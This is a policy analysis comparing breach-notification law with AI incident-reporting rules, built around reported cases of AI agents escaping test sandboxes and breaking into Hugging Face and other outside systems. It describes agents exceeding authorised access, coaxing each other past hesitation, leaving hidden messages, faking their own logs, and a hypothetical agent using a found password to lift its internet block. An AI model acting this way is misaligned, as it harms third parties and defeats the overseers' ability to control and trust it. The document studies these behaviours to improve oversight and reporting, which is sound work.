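Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was responsible. It guessed, reasonably but wrongly, that the model was either a commercial one whose user had bypassed its safeguards or one that anyone can download and run without restrictions.

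After an ordinary breach, the shop has to notify its customers whoever the thief was, but whether something is a control incident depends partly on who gave the instructions. An agent acting on its own and one that a criminal had ordered to attack could leave identical traces in the victim's logs. The guidance treats an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in material that the agent reads. Only the operator is likely to have the instructions and the agent's reasoning, so an authority that receives reports only from victims will struggle to classify them.

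Even the operator may find attribution hard when many agents work together. OpenAI's first statement named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Greenblatt puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. A business deciding whether to keep using GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know that share, but a report that named only the company, or only listed both models, would omit it.

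The agents also took up goals from one another's messages. One paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed outside its task, and another told it to go ahead. The guidance excludes instructions from an "adversarial source" but doesn't make clear whether one of the operator's other agents could count as one. Since the definition covers actions by "one or more" agents, it seems best to treat the group as a single source. Otherwise a company could argue that most of its agents had merely followed instructions.

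### Counting a behaviour that recurs

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People still call this one incident, but the visa applications could count as one incident, two if the months are counted separately, or twenty.

Anthropic's other disclosures show how much an incident count depends on the unit used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, which Anthropic appears to have counted as one incident. Anthropic's later report, which covers sensitive forms, instead sorts events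 into four kinds of behaviour. Each method is defensible, but the totals can't be compared, and a company that counted every run would look much worse than one that didn't.

Breach law counts one theft as one breach, however many records it involves, and treats the number of people affected as a separate figure. European data protection guidance also lets an organisation send a single "bundled" notification for several similar breaches that happen in the same way over a short period. An AI rule could likewise require one report per underlying cause, giving the number of runs, the outside systems affected and the first and last known dates. Companies won't always know the cause at first, so the rule would need to let them merge reports later.

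AI companies also have to find the incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and missed a fourth from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found nothing else as serious. The visa applications were discovered only after Anthropic had published that result. They were less serious, so they don't contradict it, but an agent filling in a public web form also looks much more like normal activity than one breaking into a server.

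Investigating every case in depth would be expensive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones. Independent researchers would ideally conduct, or at least review, those investigations.

### Dividing the duty

Breach law has long dealt with data that one company holds for another. Under California's first breach statute, a contractor that discovered a breach had to tell the data's owner immediately, and the owner had to tell the people affected. The GDPR requires a similar chain of notice. An AI incident can involve a model's developer, evaluator and deployer, and it's often unclear which of them should have noticed the problem.

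All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. U.S. Rep. Casar's office published a letter with questions about whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, a security testing company, had noticed unusual traffic, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Responsibility for reviewing the logs should have been assigned before the tests began.

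In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute reported the incident itself, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute was clearly the operator and had the records.

The federal government has not settled who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. The state AI laws put the whole reporting duty on the developer, which is simple, but an evaluator or deployer may be the first to see an incident, and those laws don't require either of them to pass it on. The contractor rule from breach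 law would transfer well. Under that rule, whoever is running the agent would have to tell the developer at once, and the developer would report to the authorities.

### Telling an injured third party

Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion when OpenAI got in touch, but other victims may not know that anything has happened. An official who sees an incomplete visa application has little reason to suspect that an AI model was involved, and the owner of an account may never notice that an agent has used it. The company that ran the agent may be the only one that can tell them.

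None of the rules clearly requires it to. The reporting sections in New York and Illinois don't require notice to the people harmed. The federal guidance includes "Coordinate with Affected Parties" among its ten practices, along with notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It also recommends that companies give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to them. But all of this is voluntary. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair at least in that victims can't enforce a voluntary practice.

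The White House had used stronger language a week earlier. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It told Anthropic it expected full transparency towards the organisations involved. But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement didn't make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

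Victims can't easily rely on computer crime law either. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, and they see no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts on its own. A victim might still be able to sue for negligence, but would first have to learn whose agent caused the harm.

For now, victims depend on companies' willingness to tell them. OpenAI promised to contact the owners of the other services its agents had used, and Anthropic reported that it had notified all the parties affected by its four break-ins. Notices also vary in usefulness. When an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare system's statistics portal, OpenAI notified the government by emailing a general public inbox, and later apologised for how it had handled the matter.

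A mandatory notice should go to someone responsible for security at the affected organisation. It should identify the systems and accounts involved, the dates, any data the agent copied or changed, and whether the agent still has access. If the agent used a customer's account on someone else's platform, the rule would also have to specify whether the developer or the platform tells the customer. None of this requires naming the victim publicly. Anthropic left organisations unnamed in its October report, partly at their request, while still notifying the government agencies involved.

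### Where breach law still fits

If an agent exposes people's personal data, the existing breach laws should mostly work, because the affected people are identifiable and can protect themselves in the usual ways. However, California's statute applies when an "unauthorized person" acquires the data, and a company might argue that an AI agent isn't a person. The GDPR avoids this problem because it covers unauthorised access without specifying who or what gained it. It also covers unauthorised changes to personal data, which matters if an agent corrupts records without copying them. But Fischer and Presta report that most of the known attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, so breach law wouldn't cover most of them.

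The theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, also resembles a data breach. The stolen object is easy to define, one company held it, and the copying happened at a particular time. But the developer has no list of people to notify, because the people at risk are whoever the thief might use the model against. The report would have to go to an authority that could warn likely targets or help find the thief. The developer can replace the passwords the thief used, but it cannot disable the stolen copy.

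## Harm thresholds and strict triggers

Breach laws use two kinds of trigger for notification. A strict trigger depends only on an observable event, such as a thief copying card numbers. A harm threshold requires notification only if someone has suffered harm or is likely enough to suffer it. Most AI reporting duties now in law use harm thresholds, set much higher than those in breach laws.

### The two designs in American breach law

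California's strict trigger requires notification whenever an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted data of a kind listed in the statute, regardless of how that person is likely to use it. The list has grown since 2003 and now includes medical information, passwords for online accounts, and biometric and genetic data.

Many other states add a risk-of-harm test. Florida excuses a company from notifying the people affected if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach hasn't caused identity theft or other financial harm and probably won't. Michigan's test is whether the breach is likely to cause substantial loss, injury or identity theft. States also differ on what counts as a breach. In New York, unauthorised access to the data is enough, so a company can't avoid notice by arguing that the intruder only viewed the data.

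Suppose the online shop's payroll clerk emails a file of employees' names and Social Security numbers to the wrong accountancy firm, which deletes it and confirms this in writing. California's statute probably requires letters to the employees, because an outsider acquired listed data. In Florida or Michigan, the shop could reasonably decide that nobody is at risk. Kesari found that identity theft reports rose where companies had no exemption for low-risk breaches, which is a modest argument for the Florida approach.

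But a list can also leave out dangerous breaches. California's legislators first wrote their list with identity theft in mind, and it doesn't include home addresses. Yet women staying in a refuge would obviously be in danger if a thief copied their names and home addresses. The risk-of-harm tests in other states don't solve this problem, because they only excuse companies from reporting some breaches of listed data.

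### Europe's two levels

The GDPR covers all personal data, not just listed types, and the level of risk determines whom a company must tell. After the refuge breach, the company would have to tell both the data protection authority and the women, because the risk to the women is high. The misdirected payroll file might require neither notice, given the accountants' written confirmation.

A company must report a breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to pose a risk, so it has to report when it can't tell whether there is a risk.

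In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organizations notify authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, which is already the threshold for notifying individuals. The EU's data protection authorities supported the change in early 2026, saying it would cut paperwork without weakening protection. The change needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, and the current, lower threshold applies until it becomes law.

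Much of the pressure for change comes from the volume of reports. By one law firm's annual count, European authorities received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2026, or about 160,000 in total. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, received about 3,300 reports in the year before the GDPR took effect and about 14,000 in the year after. It closed about 12,000 of those 14,000 cases within the year. More than 82% of the closed cases required no further action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan.

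The remaining 17.5% amounted to about 2,100 cases in which the organisation did have to act, nearly two-thirds of the total number of reports the office received the year before. A higher threshold would save work only to the extent that companies could pick out those cases in advance.

Some of the load also came from confusion about what had to be reported. In the GDPR's first months, the British office took about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their breach didn't need reporting.

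### The four categories in the state AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena say the three laws define the term identically. The table uses the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| Category | Is actual harm required? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Yes |
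| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes |
| A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No, but the incident must show increased risk |

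A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, among other things, risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form.

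The first three categories are harder to meet than the harm tests in breach law. Florida's test depends on whether harm is likely, so a company may have to warn people before anyone loses money. Under the AI laws, a developer whose model weights are stolen doesn't have to report the theft under the category that covers it until someone is hurt.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists changes made to SB 53 to address opposition, including narrowing some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Anthropic supported the bill at that stage, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. Three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time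 to update their positions.

### The Hugging Face incident under the state laws

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents clearly falls outside the first two categories. Nobody has reported that the agents gave OpenAI's weights to an outsider, and nobody died or was injured. The cleanup surely cost Hugging Face far less than $1 billion.

The third category comes closer to covering this incident. OpenAI's agents spread through another company's systems for a weekend before OpenAI knew about it, which most people would call a loss of control. Because nobody was hurt, the incident still isn't reportable under this category.

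That leaves the deception category, which has several elements that must all be present.

**Deception against the developer.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence came in late August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

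**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, and they got around both restrictions. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than anyone supervising them. That might explain the faked logs, but it explains the hidden messages less well.

California's AI law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill inside a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, which seems the better reading. Press accounts have tended to read the exclusion too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI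 was running.

Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with no injuries and limited costs is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. There is a decent argument that this incident did satisfy it, since the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and both happened here. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company on their own initiative is at least some evidence that a much larger attack is more likely than people had thought. But the statute gives no baseline for "increased" and no measure of "materially", so a company's lawyers could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

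California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke about two weeks before the outside investigators published their findings, so his view doesn't account for the best evidence of deception. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the law should exclude this incident.

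The threshold also makes the law hard to enforce. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definition, so if the state receives no reports, companies could be either obeying the law or ignoring it.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Governor Newsom hadn't vetoed it. He may be right, because that bill's list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and it didn't require an injury. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, which is much the same as the element of the current law that Arnold and Llerena find hardest to satisfy. SB 1047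 might therefore have led to the same argument.

### Europe's definition and the AI Office's inquiry

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also depends on harm. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
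- an infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face incident harmed nobody's health. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but calling it critical infrastructure is a stretch, and the company was able to repair the damage. The fundamental rights part might apply if the agents had exposed personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but neither company has reported such exposure. The property part is the most arguable. Rebuilding servers costs money, but the Act doesn't define "serious", and DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that the definition's terms are vague. Fischer and Presta conclude that the definition arguably doesn't cover the incident.

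The Commission's guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and so does the Code of Practice, which sets a deadline for reporting serious ones that involve a model. But the guidelines aren't binding and the Code is voluntary, so they can do little to extend the Act's definition.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway. By August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by their systems, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The AI Office found the information insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin says the first documents were provided voluntarily, so OpenAI's notice doesn't establish whether it had a duty to report.

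Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, and others have followed. But Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

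The Commission's biggest legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, since both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October thought the exemption covered them. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. That case would concern a different duty, so the Commission could win it without establishing whether the incidents had to be reported.

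Companies sometimes report an incident even when they are unsure whether they have to. Article 55 requires providers to report relevant information "without undue delay", and the Commission has told them that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI has since filed an EU incident report about a German wiki that its agents hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls it the first serious incident report since the Commission's power to fine took effect in August. A company facing a large fine may well decide to file an unnecessary report rather than risk omitting a required one. California's maximum fine of $1 million gives companies much less reason to do so.

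### Needing the answer before the report

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state laws is that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what the episode implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to help produce that knowledge, so a law shouldn't make it a condition for reporting.

The Hugging Face incident supports strict triggers. By 21 July OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company. The public got a clear account of why the agents had done so, and how far they had hidden it, only after outside investigators studied their transcripts, and OpenAI had no obligation to give the investigators access. A trigger based on the break-in would have applied in July, but people could still dispute in September whether a trigger based on deception and catastrophic risk had been met.

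Illinois eases the problem a little. A developer's duty to report begins when it has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, so it doesn't need to be certain, and it can amend its report later. But the first report must explain why the incident qualifies, so the developer has to work through the whole definition before filing.

A related problem with the harm categories is that although a death is easy to observe, its connection to a model may not be. Suppose a thief steals a model's weights in March and sells them, and in December the buyer uses the model to attack a hospital, where a patient dies. The developer might never learn that its model was involved. If it did, its report would come nine months after the theft, too late to help prevent the attack.

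Still, a trigger can reasonably require some judgement. Breach law's risk-of-harm tests also require a company to predict what a thief will do, and states have used them for about twenty years. Those tests are more workable partly because companies and regulators have seen many thousands of stolen card numbers and know roughly what follows, whereas only a handful of agents have escaped. The GDPR also requires a company to report if it doesn't know whether harm will follow, while the state AI laws give a developer in that position no clear duty to report.

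Legislators could answer much of the objection while still making reporting depend on risk. For example, they could require a developer to report any deception that subverts its controls unless the deception is unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have been reportable under that wording.

### The case against broad triggers

The usual objection to broad triggers is that they would flood small agencies with trivial reports and take developers' time away from security. The EU unit that holds the new enforcement powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web. State emergency offices have many other duties.

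This is a serious concern because models often misbehave in small ways. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Anthropic's initial scan for break-ins flagged millions of transcripts, nearly all of them harmless. If every attempt to get around a restriction had to be reported, the important ones would be very hard to find.

Comparing AI incident reporting with breach law can mislead, because the GDPR applies to millions of organisations and the state AI laws apply to a small group of developers. If ten developers each filed a report every week, an agency would receive 520 a year, little more than Europe's data protection authorities receive in a day. The British experience also suggests that vague thresholds add to an agency's work, since many callers needed help to find out that they had nothing to report. A broad trigger with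 clear terms could produce less work than a narrow but vague one.

The state laws also keep reports short, requiring little beyond a date, a brief description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light can cover a wide range of events, with narrow categories kept for more demanding disclosures. They would also let an agency adjust the scope by regulation, so it could drop a type of event once officials understood it well. Mission Local reports that even OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53 since the incident. This weakens the argument about burdens on developers.

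### Triggers that need no harm

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Both federal bills would do this to some extent, but in different ways.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies the four state categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them. It would require reports of any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and of any loss of control. The weights category closely resembles California's breach law because it names a protected asset and applies as soon as an outsider gains access to it.

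Loss of control is harder to apply because the bill doesn't define it. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, which seems to qualify. But a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could have shut down at any time, even if it didn't know it needed to.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, also introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much longer list. Its first item covers behaviour that shows a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access to systems. That plainly describes the Hugging Face incident. The item has a narrow exception for testing, which applies only if the behaviour comes solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment.

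This item is also the most likely to produce a flood of reports. A model that cheats on an ordinary coding test is arguably deceiving its evaluators, and the test isn't designed to elicit cheating. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimise "undue reporting burden" in its regulations, so the department would probably have to set a minimum level of seriousness for this item.

Other items on the list concern capabilities, such as being able to speed up cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the development of biological weapons. These don't require harm either, but they aren't really strict triggers, because the developer has to decide whether a capability could pose "serious risks" to national security or public safety. That is much like deciding whether a data breach is likely to harm anyone. A capability may also emerge gradually during training rather than in a single event,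 so the developer could have trouble saying when it learned of it.

A stricter alternative would require reports of a short list of events that a developer can see in its logs. The list might include someone taking model weights without permission, an agent entering an outside organisation's systems without authorisation, an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be offline, and an agent switching off or falsifying its own monitoring.

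| Trigger | Is actual harm required? | Does it cover the Hugging Face incident? | Closest breach-law design |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws: stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control | Yes | No | Risk-of-harm test, but satisfied only after harm occurs |
| State AI laws: deception | No, but increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Risk-of-harm test |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes | Probably not, though non-binding guidance suggests it does | Risk-of-harm test, but satisfied only after harm occurs |
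| FRONTIER Act: access to weights | No | No | California's list |
| FRONTIER Act: loss of control | No | Probably | California's list, with an undefined term |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: evading oversight or safeguards | No | Yes | California's list, with much broader items |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: dangerous capabilities | No, but possible serious risk | Probably | Risk-of-harm test |
| Unauthorised entry to an outside system | No | Yes | New York's access trigger |

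None of these copies the GDPR's rule of reporting to the authority when in doubt.

The short list would have covered Anthropic's four break-ins as well as the Hugging Face incident, and would have avoided the debate over deception. But it would have the same weakness as California's list. None of its items would cover the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted through a public government website, because the model already had internet access and entered no system without authorisation. Similarly, a list of card numbers and passwords doesn't cover the addresses in the refuge's files.

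California's legislature has dealt with such gaps by adding to its list every few years. That would be slow for AI, where the first known break-in of this kind came only six months after SB 53 took effect. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department add new items by regulation. A short list that officials can extend this way seems better than one definition broad enough for every incident. Companies would know what to report now, and officials could add new kinds of incidents without waiting for a new statute.

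## Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Breach laws mostly don't cover near-misses, which makes sense for laws designed to warn victims. Suppose a thief tries to log in to the online shop's customer database and fails, or copies the database but not the key needed to decrypt it. The 40,000 customers' card numbers are as safe as before, so customers who received a letter would have nothing useful to do in response.

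The GDPR works in much the same way. Schmitz-Berndt (2023) explains in *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive* that a company that finds a known security hole in its systems doesn't have to report it if nobody has accessed personal data. Regulators have occasionally asked for more. After Microsoft released patches for its email server software on 2 March 2021, Bavaria's data protection authority argued that any company that hadn't installed them by 9 March had to file a breach notification even if nobody had broken in, a position critics objected to.

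### Europe's partial exception

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, covers near-misses. It defines a near-miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't, whether or not anyone prevented it (European Union, 2022). Organisations can choose to report near-misses to national authorities. Doing so creates no extra obligations for them, but it doesn't prevent a criminal investigation, and authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

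Reporting is voluntary if an attack is stopped early, such as when a hospital's filter deletes a malicious email before anyone opens it. The hospital must report a break-in to its network that could have caused severe disruption, even if staff remove the intruder before any damage is done.

The European Commission originally wanted a broader reporting duty that included significant threats that could have led to a serious incident. Bart Groothuis, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, objected that a company might face tens or even hundreds of such threats in a day. He also feared that worries about liability would discourage the specialists who look for threats. The final directive left out the duty to report them.

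Schmitz-Berndt is less worried that authorities would receive too many reports. Germany and France already required reports of incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't, and the German authority received only 419 reports in a year and the French one 2,287. Those totals were too small to overwhelm either authority, but companies may not have reported everything they should have. Schmitz-Berndt takes the low numbers of reports across Europe as a sign that a legal duty alone doesn't persuade companies to report.

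Information about failed attacks can also help other organisations. Some companies set up decoy systems to lure attackers and study their methods. A break-in to a decoy harms nobody, but Schmitz-Berndt points out that the same attack could be a severe threat elsewhere.

### One fault in many copies

This argument is much stronger for AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. Whatever led one copy to try to break out is probably present in the others. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in one task out of 10,000, and a safeguard stops it during testing. Once customers have given the model a million tasks, the developer should expect about 100 attempts, some of them on computers with weaker safeguards. The developer can learn of this risk from the near-miss in testing, before anyone gets hurt.

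Different companies' models may also have similar faults. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If other developers had heard in May, when a team at OpenAI first saw agents getting online, they might have searched their own records two months earlier. But they might have ignored the warning, since they searched only after a break-in at a well-known company.

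Early warning matters more when a fault is hard to repair. If someone finds a hole in the shop's payment software, the maker can publish a patch for every shop that uses it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) caution that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model. Businesses may therefore have to rely for a while on safeguards outside the model, such as tighter permissions, and they need to know which behaviour to guard against.

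A collection of near-misses can also reveal more than any single one. Hoefer suggests that it could show which safeguards catch recurring failures, and which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead towards harm. Companies could then spend less time on behaviour that is fairly harmless.

### What counts as a control near-miss

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near-miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An event therefore qualifies only if the outcome it nearly led to would have been a control incident, meaning significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight.

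Suppose an agent is fixing software in a sealed test environment and finds an administrator's password in an old log file. Nobody has told it to go online, but it decides to use the password to turn off the block on internet access. It writes the command, but the test's time limit ends the run before the agent can send it. This is a control near-miss. The block held only because time ran out, and another copy of the model might finish in time.

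Now suppose the agent writes the same command because an attacker hid an instruction to write it in one of the software files, and the time limit again ends the run. This is not a control near-miss. The guidance counts prompt injection as an instruction, so even sending the command would not have been a control incident.

The distinction is useful because only the first case is evidence that the model will try to get around its limits on its own. But the company should remove the password in both cases, and it may need time to work out why the agent wrote the command. A reporting rule would do better to accept reports of both and ask for the suspected cause, which the company could correct later.

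The term "near-miss" has another meaning in safety research. Wei and Heim use it for an event that could have caused harm but didn't, even if something had already gone wrong. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted would arguably be a near-miss in their sense, but under the federal guidance they look like a control incident. A law that only required reports of "near-misses" would leave companies unsure whether it meant events that nearly broke a limit, which are probably far more common, or events that broke one and nearly hurt somebody.

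The guidance recommends that each company set its own criteria and severity scores for near-misses. It leaves a common severity scale to future work, so different companies' near-miss totals won't be comparable yet.

### Mandatory reports and voluntary channels

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Near-misses greatly outnumber harmful events in the research they cite. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A law that requires reports only after a death or serious injury therefore leaves out most of the evidence.

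These industries mostly deal with this by combining government-mandated reports of severe events with voluntary reports of the rest. Wei and Heim think mandatory reporting alone may not be enough for AI either, because severe events are rare and knowledge of smaller ones is spread among many people. They say near-miss reporting is usually voluntary but could be mandatory. Either way, they find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near-miss.

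Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system, and breach law has nothing comparable. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to penalise the senders, though this immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system received more than 2 million reports between 1975 and 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year.

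However, a similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers may be reluctant too, because they compete intensely and already hold back technical information. The aviation system also depends on individual staff being willing to report, and far fewer people at AI developers would know about a near-miss.

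Researchers and policy experts disagree about how much reporting should be voluntary. A source quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reporting mandatory for high-consequence events, such as deaths, and voluntary for near-misses. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also want both mandatory and voluntary channels, plus a third for the public. But they found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

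GovAI went further in September 2026, recommending that governments make near-miss reporting mandatory and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious near-misses. It noted that the public knows about recent AI incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. The public is even less likely to learn about near-misses, because there is no victim to come forward. A mandatory rule is also more practical because there are few frontier developers.

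One way to limit such a duty is to tie it to the developer's existing claims about its safeguards. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to make a "national security case" for each frontier system before deploying it, and then to report any event that weakens a claim in that case. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not turn off their own internet block, it would have to report the near-miss with the administrator's password. However, a developer could avoid reports by making vaguer claims, so someone would have to review the claims first.

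### Handling thousands of reports

Suppose a developer's monitoring flags 20,000 possible near-misses in a year, and each takes a person two hours to review. That comes to 40,000 hours, or about 22 staff-years at 1,800 hours each. A large AI company could staff this work, but an agency probably could not, since one company's cases would occupy more than half of the 36-person unit that enforces the rules in the EU.

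Incident reports are not much use if nobody reads them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how to triage information about AI incidents among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Several methods can reduce the work without discarding the information. The table uses the same 20,000 episodes, assumed to fall into 40 types.

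| Method | Time for detailed review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review every episode | 40,000 hours | Too slow for most agencies |
| Review a random sample of 400 | 800 hours | Likely to miss rare failures |
| Sort by type of failure and review five of each | 400 hours, plus sorting | A new failure may end up in a familiar group |
| Publish or file a summary every three months | Little for the agency | Too slow for urgent problems |

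Random sampling is good at measuring common problems. If 20 of the 400 sampled episodes, or 5%, were serious, the developer could estimate about 1,000 serious episodes among the 20,000, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 1,500. But if a particularly dangerous failure occurred only ten times in the year, the sample would miss all ten cases about four times out of five.

Grouping works better for rare failures, as long as someone recognises them as different. AI can do much of the sorting, as Anthropic showed when it had Claude review millions of flagged transcripts. But in the password example, a system that sorted only by the agent's actions would group both cases together, even though the model caused one and an attacker caused the other.

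NIS2 already uses periodic summaries. Every three months, each country sends the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, anonymised totals of the incidents, threats and near-misses that organisations have reported. ENISA passes on its findings every six months. AI developers could send similar summaries themselves, with a count for each type of failure and the number of tasks they monitored. But if a model found a new way out of its test environment the day after a summary was sent, the authority might not hear about it for three months.

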